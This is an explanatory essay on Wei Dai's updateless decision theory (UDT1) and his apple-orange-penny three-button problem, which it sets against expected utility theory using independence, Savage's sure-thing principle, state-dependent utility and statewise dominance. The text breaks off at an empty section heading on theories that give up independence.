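# Updateless decision theory (UDT1) and the three-button problem: can it choose what expected utility cannot?

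## The three boxes, the three buttons and the theory they challenge

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result of each option depends on facts the agent does not know. Most decision theorists start from expected utility maximisation, in which the agent scores each possible result, weights each score by the result's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed an alternative, updateless decision theory, in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. In its first version, UDT1, an agent chooses the output whose consequences it most prefers across all the worlds it might be in, without first discarding the worlds that its observations rule out.

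In October 2009 Dai described a choice that he thought an agent could make under UDT1 but never by maximising expected utility. The choice involves an apple, an orange and a penny. Readers immediately disagreed about whether the example worked, and some were unsure what it was meant to show.

The three-button problem came up in the comments under Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), a post about why human preferences seem to divide into beliefs and values. Beliefs correspond roughly to the probabilities in expected utility theory, and values to the utilities, so Dai asked the narrower question of why expected utility maximisation describes human choice even approximately. In the comments he said that an agent using his own theory, UDT1, need not have separate beliefs and values, or at least that its beliefs would concern only mathematical facts, not empirical ones. A reader who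 had not kept up with the theory asked for an example.

Dai replied with a problem in which you may choose one of three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds either an apple or an orange, depending on a coin that Dai has already flipped. An expected-utility maximiser, he wrote, has no reason to choose the opaque box, "regardless of your probability function and utility function", but an agent using UDT1 can choose it.

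Dai did not specify a fair coin, and his claim is meant to hold whatever probability you give to heads. In another comment he specified an apple if the coin landed heads and an orange if it landed tails. He also added that the universe ends right after you eat the fruit, so you can't be choosing for the sake of a varied diet or any later use of the fruit. Because the opaque box costs a penny, choosing it shows a definite preference. If it were free, someone who liked apples and oranges equally might choose it out of indifference.

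An agent using UDT1 treats the coin's two possible results as two "world programs", P1 for heads and P2 for tails, each of which may describe the whole universe. Dai's agent considers both and prefers the pair (apple, orange) to the pairs (apple, apple) and (orange, orange). If it prefers the mixed pair by enough to cover the penny, it takes the third box.

### From boxes to buttons

One reader wondered whether a person might like things that come in opaque boxes. Expected utility theory allows such a taste, and it would give the person an ordinary reason to pay the penny. Dai answered that the opaque box was only a way of framing a problem meant to be about preferences for apples and oranges, and that he could specify it with three identical buttons instead. The reader asked him to write out that version, but nobody in the thread did.

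The following is therefore a reconstruction. Dai has flipped a coin and kept the result to himself. You face three buttons that look and feel the same, and he tells you what each one does. The first gives you an apple and the second gives you an orange. The third takes a penny from you and gives you an apple if the coin landed heads or an orange if it landed tails. You press one button, once, and the universe ends when you have eaten the fruit.

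| | Heads (P1) | Tails (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| First button | apple | apple |
| Second button | orange | orange |
| Third button | apple, less a penny | orange, less a penny |

The change removes any attraction that opacity or surprise packaging might have. It leaves the payoffs exactly as they were.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice like this in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a feature of the world that affects how the act turns out but that the agent does not control. An outcome is what the agent ends up with and cares about for its own sake. In the button problem, the acts are the three presses and the states are heads and tails. The natural list of outcomes is an apple or an orange, with or without the loss of a penny. A good part of the dispute over Dai's example is about whether this list is the right one.

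Each state has a probability, which most theorists read as the agent's degree of confidence that the state is the actual one. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is then

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state),

where the sum runs over all the states.

A small example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has a utility of 5 whether it rains or not. Getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. So:

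- EU(take the umbrella) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- EU(leave it at home) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker would rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to reflect how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as which it prefers.

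The usual way to find such numbers is to offer gambles. Suppose that you rank three holidays, with Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, and that you would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a gamble giving a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok counts as 3/4. If we set the ends of the scale at 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would count as 4, and no choice would change. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps reflect your preferences.

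Utility here summarizes an agent's preferences, which need not be selfish or aimed at pleasure. The theory does not require anyone to prefer apples to oranges, or the reverse. Dai's claim is therefore strong, because he has to rule out the third button for every set of preferences the theory can represent.

### Independence

The formula values each state separately and then adds up the results. To defend the claim that a sensible person's preferences should fit this formula, decision theorists usually place conditions on preferences and prove that anyone who meets them acts as though maximising expected utility.

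John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known proof of this kind in 1944, for preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), their result rests on four conditions. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth condition is independence, which Dai singled out in his post because every derivation of expected utility he knew of assumes some form of it.

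In Dai's informal wording, "what you prefer to happen in one possible world" does not depend on what you think happens in the others. Suppose A or B might happen in one world, and C or D in another. If you prefer A with C to B with C, you must also prefer A with D to B with D. Swapping C for D changes both options equally, so it should not reverse your preference between A and B.

Suppose the letters stand for fruit, and you prefer (apple, orange) to (orange, orange). The two pairs differ only under heads, where you would rather have the apple. By independence, you must still want the apple under heads when tails also brings an apple, so you must prefer (apple, apple) to (orange, apple). A person who wants the two worlds to contain different fruit violates independence, because they want an apple under heads if tails brings an orange, and an orange under heads if tails brings an apple.

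Independence concerns outcomes in different worlds, only one of which is real, so nobody ever holds both the apple from the heads world and the orange from the tails world. It places no limit on how goods combine within a world. One reader offered a supposed counterexample: a Nintendo is better than a PlayStation if you also get a Nintendo game, and worse if you also get a PlayStation game. Dai pointed out that the console and the game arrive in the same world. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore give the matching pair a high utility.

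Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the condition for lotteries. If you find prize B at least as good as prize A, you must also find a lottery that gives B with probability p and a third prize C otherwise at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. This must hold for any C and any p. The chance of C is the same in both lotteries, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Stated abstractly, the condition is hard to resist, but many people break it in practice. The French economist Maurice Allais produced the famous case in 1953. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4:

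| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also prefer L3 to L4. Yet within each pair the last column is the same for both lotteries, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. No assignment of utilities yields both preferences, at least if the dollar amounts fully describe the outcomes. People who choose this way can point out that L2 guarantees $2,400, and that leaving with nothing after turning down a sure thing seems worse than leaving with nothing from a gamble that was always likely to pay nothing. So violating independence is not obviously a mistake. That reason doesn't apply to the fruit problem, because every button is certain to deliver a piece of fruit.

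Dai thought that human preferences do satisfy independence, at least approximately. He set aside cases of indexical uncertainty, in which a person is unsure who, where or when he is within a world. His earlier problem about buttons and copied people is one such case.

### The sure-thing principle

Lotteries are a slightly awkward fit for Dai's example. If the coin is fair, (apple, orange) and (orange, apple) are the same lottery, an even chance of each fruit, although they assign the fruits to different worlds. Distinguishing them requires the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In Savage's framework, an agent has preferences over acts, and each act is a list of the outcomes it yields in each state. The states are not given probabilities in advance. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, those preferences determine a unique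 probability for each state and a utility for each outcome.

His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. When two acts yield the same outcome in some set of states, the agent should ignore those states in comparing them. Four acts show how it works:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| f | apple | apple |
| g | orange | apple |
| f′ | apple | orange |
| g′ | orange | orange |

The acts f and g agree under tails, and so do f′ and g′. Under heads, f matches f′ and g matches g′. If you find g at least as good as f, you must therefore find g′ at least as good as f′. Dai used these same four combinations to explain independence, and his third option is f′ minus a penny.

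Savage needed a further axiom to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Suppose that you would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails. This preference shows that you think heads more likely, unless the prize is worth more to you when the coin lands heads. Savage ruled out that exception with an axiom called state neutrality, which requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state that has any chance of being actual. If the ranking seems to vary between states, the outcomes need to be described in more detail. For example, a bathing suit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis courts, so the outcome should be "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" rather than "I have a bathing suit".

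State neutrality and the sure-thing principle are separate conditions. A person violates state neutrality but not the sure-thing principle if, whatever happens in the other world, they prefer apples to oranges when the coin lands heads and oranges to apples when it lands tails. A person who only wants the worlds to differ violates the sure-thing principle. Either person might pay for the third button.

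### Statewise dominance

Another rule, statewise dominance, needs no probabilities. One act dominates another statewise if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, and an agent who respects statewise dominance always prefers the dominating act. Suppose a fourth button delivers the same fruit as the third but costs two pennies. The third button dominates it because pressing the third leaves you a penny better off whichever way the coin landed.

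The rule is safe only when the states do not depend on what the agent does. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who considers two cases, passing an exam and failing it. In either case she has more fun if she has not studied, so she concludes that she should not study. She overlooks that studying changes her chance of passing. In Dai's problem, the choice of button cannot affect the coin, because Dai flipped it before making the offer.

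But dominance applies only if the agent can judge which of two outcomes is better in the heads world without considering the tails world, and vice versa. Anyone who maximises expected utility can do this, because the formula gives each outcome its own value in each state. Dai's agent ranks pairs of outcomes, one from each world, so it may be unable to say which outcome is better in one world until it knows what happens in the other. Does UDT1 then permit a choice that expected utility theory forbids, and if so, is that choice worth having?

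## Wei Dai's view: preferences can span possible worlds

Dai had published UDT1 two months before the fruit problem, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He designed it for an artificial agent, combining other LessWrong users' ideas with some of his own, and hoped it would avoid the paradoxes of existing theories. Like ordinary expected utility maximisation, it uses a utility function and a probability-weighted sum. But a UDT1 agent assigns a utility to what happens in all the worlds on its list, taken together, rather than to what happens in one world.

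### How the algorithm chooses

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can access its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return another string, Y, as its decision. Dai is asking what S should be, so "Run S" does not answer the question of what to return.

To compare Y with some other output Z, the algorithm works out what would follow if S returned each one on input X. If a program P calls S as a subroutine on input X and S returns Y, P continues with Y, and anyone who knows P's code can trace what it does next. The choice can also affect programs that never call S. If a program calls a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S for the same input, then settling what S returns also settles what S′ returns.

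To extend this from abstract computations to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Preferences about the universe then become preferences about how the program runs. Because the agent may not know which program its universe corresponds to, Dai gives it a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and preferences that cover the whole list. An execution history is a complete run of one program. If E1 is a history of P1, E2 a history of P2, and so on, the vector ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ describes what happens in every world program. The utility function U assigns a number to each such vector.

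The algorithm must also determine which vector each output would bring about. In principle it could deduce this from the code, but no real agent can deduce everything that code implies. Dai therefore assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that analyzes the programs and assigns a probability to each vector, supposing that S returns Y. He admitted that nobody knew how to build one, or how to translate a person's preferences faithfully into preferences about programs.

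For each possible output, the algorithm multiplies the utility of each vector by the vector's probability and adds up the products. It then returns the output with the highest total. Dai called this last step a temporary placeholder because it assumes that maximising expected utility is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated the algorithm more formally. To specify a UDT1 agent, a designer has to supply:

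- a set of inputs X that the agent might receive;
- a set of outputs Y that it might return;
- for each world program Pi, a set of execution histories that Pi might produce, so far as the agent or its designers know;
- a utility function U, which assigns a real number to every vector E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ containing one history for each program;
- a mathematical intuition M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that every program Pi would have the history Ei if the agent returned Y on receiving X.

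For any given X and Y, the probabilities M(X, Y, E) add up to 1. When the agent receives X, it computes for each output

EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the vectors E, and it returns the Y with the highest value. (In UDT1.1, Dai's revision of 2010, the agent evaluates whole mappings from inputs to outputs instead of single outputs.) McAllister adds that M does not need complete access to the programs' source code. It needs only enough information to estimate how they would run under each output.

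The only probabilities in the formula come from M, and they are about how the programs would run. The formula doesn't include a probability that P1, rather than P2, is the real world. If the agent gives one world more weight than another, that weight has to be part of U.

### UDT1 and the third button

Dai described his fruit-choosing agent by ranking vectors, which he wrote in angle brackets. Stored copies of the comment have lost the brackets and their contents, leaving "by preferring to and as the outcomes of world programs P1 and P2". When a reader asked about the notation, Dai pointed to the paragraph on vectors in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. There he first covers agents whose preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, then adds that "more generally" a utility function on vectors can represent any agent's preferences. He placed the fruit example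 in this wider category. The gaps in the damaged sentence fit one preferred vector and two lower-ranked ones. With three boxes on offer, the missing text must have been ⟨apple, orange⟩, followed by ⟨apple, apple⟩ and ⟨orange, orange⟩ in either order.

Wei Dai gave no utilities, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the agent assigns 6 to getting the same fruit in both worlds and 10 to getting different fruits, regardless of which fruit it gets in which world. The agent pays the penny either in both worlds or in neither. Suppose also that paying in both takes 0.01 off the total.

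P1 and P2 both call S with the same input, Dai's offer, which contains no information about how the coin landed. The mathematical intuition is simple here, because each output leads to a single vector with probability 1.

| Output | Vector | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| First button | ⟨apple, apple⟩ | 6 |
| Second button | ⟨orange, orange⟩ | 6 |
| Third button | ⟨apple, orange⟩, less a penny | 10 − 0.01 = 9.99 |

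UDT1 presses the third button, and would do so at any price below 4. Its calculation doesn't use the probability of heads. If Dai had used a coin that landed heads nine times in ten, the agent would still calculate a value of 9.99, unless its designer had given it a different U for that case.

As Dai later noticed, an agent can prefer ⟨apple, orange⟩ to both uniform vectors without violating independence. The agent in the table violates independence because it wants the two worlds to have different fruits, whichever world gets which. The score of 10 for ⟨orange, apple⟩ therefore matters, even though that vector is not on offer.

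### Separable preferences

Preferences are separable if the utility of a vector is a sum with one term for each world:

U(E1, E2) = f1(E1) + f2(E2).

The fruit agent's preferences cannot take this form. If they did, U(apple, apple) + U(orange, orange) would equal U(apple, orange) + U(orange, apple), because both totals include each world's value for an apple and for an orange exactly once. But the totals are 12 and 20. Choosing different numbers with the same ranking would not help, because the agent ranks ⟨apple, orange⟩ above ⟨apple, apple⟩, which would require an orange to be worth more than an apple in P2. It also ranks ⟨orange, apple⟩ above ⟨orange, orange⟩, which would require the opposite.

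When preferences are separable, the usual theory comes back. *Towards a New Decision Theory* says that a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function on the history of each program can then represent them. The distribution is a prior, meaning the probabilities an agent starts with before it observes anything. To find one, choose positive weights p1 and p2 that add up to 1, and divide each world's term by its weight:

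U(E1, E2) = p1 × u1(E1) + p2 × u2(E2), where u1 = f1/p1 and u2 = f2/p2.

This has the form of an expected utility. Take an agent for whom an apple adds 3 in the heads world and 1 in the tails world, while an orange adds nothing in either. We can describe it as thinking that heads has a probability of 3/4 and valuing an apple at 4 in either world. This agent scores the first button at 4, the second at 0 and the third at 2.99, so it presses the first and takes the free apple.

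We could equally well describe the same agent as thinking the coin fair and valuing an apple at 6 if the coin landed heads and at 2 if it landed tails. Both descriptions imply the same preferences over vectors, so no choice between the buttons could distinguish them. Savage's state neutrality axiom rules out the second description by requiring the apple to be worth the same in both worlds. Without an assumption like this, separable preferences guarantee that a prior exists but do not determine which one.

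### Not updating

UDT1 is called "updateless" because its agent does not update its probabilities on what it learns. A standard agent that learns the coin landed heads gives all its probability to the heads world. A UDT1 agent instead treats what it has learned as part of the input X, then calculates what would happen across the entire list of programs if S returned Y on that input.

In many cases this makes no difference to what the agent does. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. It earns a logarithmic score, which is higher the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. After seeing one red ball, a standard agent updates and says 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red.

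The UDT1 agent gets 4/9 by considering all the orders in which the balls could come out. S receives the input "one red ball so far" only in runs that began with a red ball, so its answer to that input affects the score only in those runs. The next ball is red in 4/9 of them, and answering 4/9 gives the highest average score. The agent also considers the runs that began with a white ball, but they don't affect which answer is best.

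The two approaches give different answers in counterfactual mugging, a problem involving a powerful predictor called Omega. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid the $100 had the coin landed heads. The coin has landed heads, and you must decide whether to pay.

Dai modelled the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and values money in proportion to its amount. If Omega predicts reliably, the balances are as follows:

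| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates on heads considers only the heads column, where paying leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100, so it refuses. The UDT1 agent considers both columns and pays. Omega doesn't have to be very accurate for paying to be the better policy. Paying costs the agent $50 on average (half of $100), and each percentage point it adds to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth $50 (half of 1 per cent of $10,000). The agent should therefore pay if being a payer raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

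*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) accounts for the result in much the same way: your decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight, and learning which one you are in changes nothing.

The utility function in this example is half the balance under heads plus half the balance under tails, which is separable. An agent can therefore pay Omega and still satisfy independence if it keeps its original prior when it learns how the coin landed.

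In Dai's fruit problem, by contrast, you learn nothing about the coin before you press a button, so an agent that always updates would face the same table as one that never does. The agent chooses the third button because its preferences are not separable. Success with counterfactual mugging is therefore no argument for paying the penny. Someone might accept everything Dai says about Omega and still think that a sensible person's preferences obey independence.

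But the two departures fit together. Suppose Dai shows the fruit agent a coin that landed heads and then offers it an apple or an orange. If the agent updates by throwing away P2, it has no basis for choosing, because the fruit it wants in P1 depends on the fruit in P2. An agent with such preferences has to keep track of worlds that it knows are not its own, even those it cannot influence. In the urn problem, the agent could ignore runs that its answer did not affect, because the score in one run did not change the value of a score in another. The fruit agent cannot ignore such worlds, because an orange that arrives in P2 whatever the agent does is still a reason for it to choose the apple in P1.

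### Beliefs and values

Dai's interest in the fruit came from a larger puzzle about why we treat beliefs and values so differently. We tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong, and that values either can't be or can be only to a lesser degree. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* gives the example of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an ideal version of humanity would want. Such an AI would replace people's wrong beliefs with right ones but treat their values with much more respect. If the boundary between beliefs and values is only one convenient way of describing preferences, it is hard to see why we should treat the two so differently.

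Even an expected-utility maximiser's preferences do not fully determine the boundary between its beliefs and its values. One commenter imagined an agent that likes bananas twice as much as apples and is indifferent between an apple and a 50 per cent chance of a banana. We could also describe this agent as giving the banana a 20 per cent chance and liking bananas five times as much as apples. The commenter acknowledged that changing one belief alone might create inconsistencies elsewhere, so a redescription has to adjust beliefs and values together. Dai cited a more general result from Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor. Two probability functions can represent any preferences that a probability function and a utility function can, and we can mix the two until neither is clearly the "beliefs".

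Dai suggested some reasons why people might nonetheless have come to separate beliefs from values. Keeping probabilities in one place saves work, since only they need updating when new evidence comes in. A shared prior also makes it easier to pass on information. If you and I started from the same probabilities and you trust me, I can tell you my conclusion without going through all my evidence. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show that every rational agent must separate the two, and Dai offered UDT1 as a theory under which an agent might not.

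Dai concluded that someone who chooses the third box has no belief about which of the two world programs is real. In expected utility theory, an agent's confidence that P1 is real is the weight p1 that multiplies the utility of what happens there. The fruit agent's preferences are not separable, so no weights and utilities can reproduce them.

Offering the agent bets would not reveal a hidden probability either, at least if the stakes were fruit. Savage's test is whether someone would rather win a prize on heads or on tails, and it works only if they prefer the prize to what they get if they lose. This agent is indifferent between a certain apple and a certain orange, so neither fruit can serve as the prize. It is also indifferent between ⟨apple, orange⟩ and ⟨orange, apple⟩, but that doesn't mean it thinks the coin is fair.

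Bets for money are harder for Dai to dismiss. The agent might have non-separable preferences about fruit and ordinary ones about pennies. Suppose losing a penny takes 0.005 off its total in each world, which is consistent with the 0.01 in the table. The agent would then accept any bet on the coin at better than even odds, and an observer would naturally conclude that it thought heads and tails equally likely. So the fruit preferences alone don't show that the agent has no belief about the coin. Dai needs either an agent whose preferences are non-separable for everything it cares about, or a reason not to count the weights on pennies as beliefs.

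He found a reason of the latter kind in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), where he compared four accounts of the weights we give to possible worlds. They might be beliefs about which world is real. If all the worlds are real, they might be beliefs about which one we are in. They might measure how real each world is, if reality comes in degrees. Or all the worlds might be real, and the weights might represent how much we care about each.

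Dai leaned towards the last account, mainly because the initial weights seem unavoidably arbitrary. A prior is meant to describe complete ignorance, yet any particular prior favours some worlds over others, and it is hard to say what could justify that before there is any evidence. Arbitrariness is less of a problem in what someone cares about. On this account, the fruit agent's equal weights on pennies mean that it cares equally about money in the two worlds, and they don't show which world it believes is real.

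One reader thought this would license wishful thinking, since if the weights are up to us, we could care only about worlds in which everything goes well. Dai replied that people can't simply choose what they care about, any more than they can make themselves content by assigning infinite utility to everything. He asked whether the reader, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would start putting all his money into lottery tickets. If not, the reader already cared more about worlds that follow simple, regular laws. The reader granted that this was a good point, though he had also argued that his memories of wishes failing were evidence about which world he was in. Dai's reply explains why someone who accepts his account could still behave sensibly, but it does not show that the account is correct. A person who thinks only one world is real can still insist that the fruit agent ought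 to have an opinion about the coin.

In the discussion of the fruit problem, Dai had denied that the agent has empirical beliefs, but not that it has mathematical ones. A reader asked what to call its empirical information, if not beliefs. Another suggested that the agent's state of knowledge corresponds to its beliefs, and that its values are the part that does not update. Dai conceded that one could see UDT as having "its own dichotomy between beliefs and values", but thought the dividing line was very different from the human one.

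In McAllister's notation, that line separates M from U. The agent's probability that Omega's prediction program will return a certain answer belongs to M, since it concerns what code would do. The agent's observations enter through X. The weights it gives to heads and tails belong to U, as does its taste for apples. A participant in a later discussion, *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, complained that this merges probability and utility into "one huge mathematical object" that people would find much harder to discover by introspection. People can usually say whether they like apples and how likely they think heads is, but to use UDT1 they would also have to say how much they like an apple in one world given that there is an orange in another.

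## The expected-utility view: the third option is never worth a penny

To use UDT1, you might have to say how much an apple in one world is worth to you given an orange in another. Someone who maximises expected utility never has to do this. If the result of the coin toss doesn't change how much they value an apple or an orange, a short proof shows that they should not press the third button.

Let a be the utility of an apple, o the utility of an orange, p the probability of heads, and c the utility of a penny, which is greater than zero. The first button is worth a and the second is worth o. The third is worth

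p × a + (1 − p) × o − c.

The first two terms are a weighted average of a and o, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The third button is therefore worth at most the better fruit minus a penny, and that fruit is available for free.

Suppose that an apple is worth 10, an orange 8 and a penny 0.01:

| Probability of heads | Free apple | Free orange | Third button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 8.19 |
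| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 8.99 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 9.79 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 9.99 |

Even someone certain of heads who pressed the third button would pay a penny for an apple they could have for free. If both fruits were worth 10, the third button would be worth 9.99 at any odds.

In the comments on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, one reader made a similar point. Anyone who can afford the third box already has a penny, so they could flip it to choose between the two free boxes, and keep it. If Dai's coin is fair, this gives the same chance of each fruit as the third box does. Given the values in the table, nothing else about the third box matters, so the free flip is just as good.

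Another reader thought Dai must be assuming that expected utility theory requires independence, that losing a penny has some cost, and that the utility function can't mention what happens in the world programs. Those who think an expected-utility maximizer can make the same choice as UDT1 deny the third assumption. The averaging proof also assumes, though he didn't list it, that each fruit is worth the same in both worlds.

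### Dai's correction

Dai noticed this gap himself while answering the reader who had asked about the Nintendo and the PlayStation. He had reasoned that, by independence, you must prefer either an apple or an orange under heads, and that this preference must be the same whatever happens under tails. You should therefore take the fruit you prefer for free.

But your preference under heads doesn't determine your preference under tails. You could want an apple if the coin landed heads and an orange if it landed tails, regardless of what happens in the other world. The third box would then hold the fruit you want in both cases. Dai conceded, "Technically, my example is wrong."

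Suppose that under heads an apple is worth 10 and an orange 4, while under tails an apple is worth 3 and an orange 9. With a fair coin, and before subtracting the penny, the four possible vectors score as follows:

| Vector | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| (apple, apple) | (10 + 3)/2 | 6.5 |
| (orange, orange) | (4 + 9)/2 | 6.5 |
| (apple, orange) | (10 + 9)/2 | 9.5 |
| (orange, apple) | (4 + 3)/2 | 3.5 |

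This agent should take the third option at any price below 3. It still maximises expected utility, with one term for each world, but its utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of a fruit depends on how the coin landed. Independence doesn't rule out such tastes, though they seem strange when the coin has no effect on the fruit.

For the third option to win, the agent's ranking of the fruits has to reverse between the worlds. It can beat the free apple only if the agent prefers an orange under tails, and it can beat the free orange only if the agent prefers an apple under heads. Someone who strongly prefers apples under heads and slightly prefers them under tails should take the apple. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (1999) draws the same distinction between cardinal state dependence, in which the amounts vary, and ordinal state dependence, in which the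 ranking varies too. It deals only with the cardinal kind, since it assumes that more money is better in every state. Dai's exception needs the ordinal kind. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that this kind satisfies Savage's separability condition but violates what this discussion has called state neutrality.

Dai's claim holds for any probability and utility functions, as he said, if a utility function has to treat "an apple" as the same outcome in both worlds. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, observe that theorems which derive a unique probability from an agent's preferences depend on a similar choice of which outcomes to count as constant, and that several choices are often possible. Counting an apple as constant across coin flips is natural for most people, but the averaging proof depends on that assumption.

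### The two-box test

After his correction, Dai claimed only that you shouldn't prefer both kinds of opaque box to the transparent ones. One kind, (apple, orange), holds an apple if the coin landed heads and an orange if it landed tails, and the other, (orange, apple), reverses them. We can test for this preference by offering someone a free apple, a free orange or one of the opaque boxes for a penny, then asking what they would choose if the other opaque box took its place. If they would pay in both cases, they prefer both (apple, orange) and (orange, apple) to either fruit for certain.

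This combination violates independence. As the fruit example showed, anyone who prefers (apple, orange) to (orange, orange) must also prefer (apple, apple) to (orange, apple). But paying for the second opaque box means preferring (orange, apple) to (apple, apple), which contradicts this.

The argument uses no probabilities, so an unusual opinion about the coin can't justify paying twice. Neither can state-dependent tastes, since the argument holds even if a fruit is worth different amounts in the two worlds.

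The sums that showed that the fruit agent's preferences were non-separable lead to the same conclusion. An expected-utility maximiser must give the two mixed vectors the same total score as the two uniform ones, so the mixed vectors can't both score higher. In the state-dependent example, the totals are 9.5 + 3.5 and 6.5 + 6.5, both 13.

This equality implies that when the two free fruits are equally good, whatever you gain by swapping one of them for the first opaque box, you would lose by swapping it for the second. The agent in the example gains 3 from one and loses 3 from the other. So if you see someone pay for the third box, you can't tell whether they violate independence or just have state-dependent tastes until you know what they would do with the opposite box.

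### If you don't know which face gives the apple

When Dai first described the opaque box, he said that its contents depended on a coin flip but not which face went with which fruit, and this omission affects the box's value. If you think the two possible rules are equally likely, whichever way the coin landed, you have an even chance of each fruit. Under heads, that chance is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 to the agent with state-dependent tastes, and under tails it is worth (3 + 9)/2 = 6. The box is therefore worth 6.5 on average, the same as either free fruit, but only 6.49 after the penny.

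The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers, or on the coin being fair. A box that is equally likely to follow either rule is worth the average of the two opaque boxes. Because the two sums above are equal, its value is also the average of the two free fruits, so it can't be worth more than the better fruit. Dai's original claim so holds again, even for people with state-dependent tastes.

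This result requires even odds and an agent whose tastes depend only on the coin. If the agent gives a probability of 0.51 to the rule that pairs heads with the apple, the box is worth 0.51 × 9.5 + 0.49 × 3.5 = 6.56, so it is worth paying a penny for. If the agent's tastes also varied with Dai's rule, the agent might want an apple in exactly the cases where the box held one.

### Dominance

Statewise dominance gives another reason to refuse the third option, without using probabilities or independence. It does require that the outcomes are just fruits, with or without the loss of a penny, and that you rank them the same way in both worlds.

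If you like apples at least as much as oranges, the free apple is better than the third option however the coin landed. If it landed heads, both options give you an apple, but the third costs you a penny. If it landed tails, the third option gives you an orange, which you like no better than an apple, and still costs you a penny. If you prefer oranges, the free orange is better in both cases for the same reason.

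There is a tempting shortcut that doesn't work. Under heads it would be silly to pay for an apple when there is a free one, and under tails it would be silly to pay for an orange, so one might conclude that the third option must be silly. But an option can be second-best in every world and still be the best choice. Consider the agent with state-dependent tastes again:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
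| Free apple | 10 | 3 |
| Free orange | 4 | 9 |
| Third option | 9.99 | 8.99 |

The third option isn't the best in either world, but each free fruit is a bad mistake in one of them. Neither fruit dominates the third option, because dominance requires a single option to do better in both worlds.

Savage linked dominance with separability through his sure-thing principle, which he first presented informally. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Democrats would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Republicans would, so he buys it without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann show that this reasoning can support two different conditions. They also prove that, for anyone with complete and transitive preferences, state neutrality is equivalent to a strong form of statewise dominance, even without the separability that Savage had suggested was needed. A person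 can therefore reject independence and still have to obey dominance.

UDT1's fruit agent violates both. It is indifferent between a sure apple and a sure orange, so by dominance it should refuse to pay to have a coin choose between them. Instead it values the third option at 9.99 and either free fruit at 6.

Baccelli and Hartmann report a widely held view that separability is contentious while statewise dominance is essentially beyond dispute. They add that dominance can be questioned to the extent that one can question whether rationality requires people to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Dai's defender has to either question that requirement or describe the outcomes in more detail than "an apple" or "an orange".

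### Theories that give up independence

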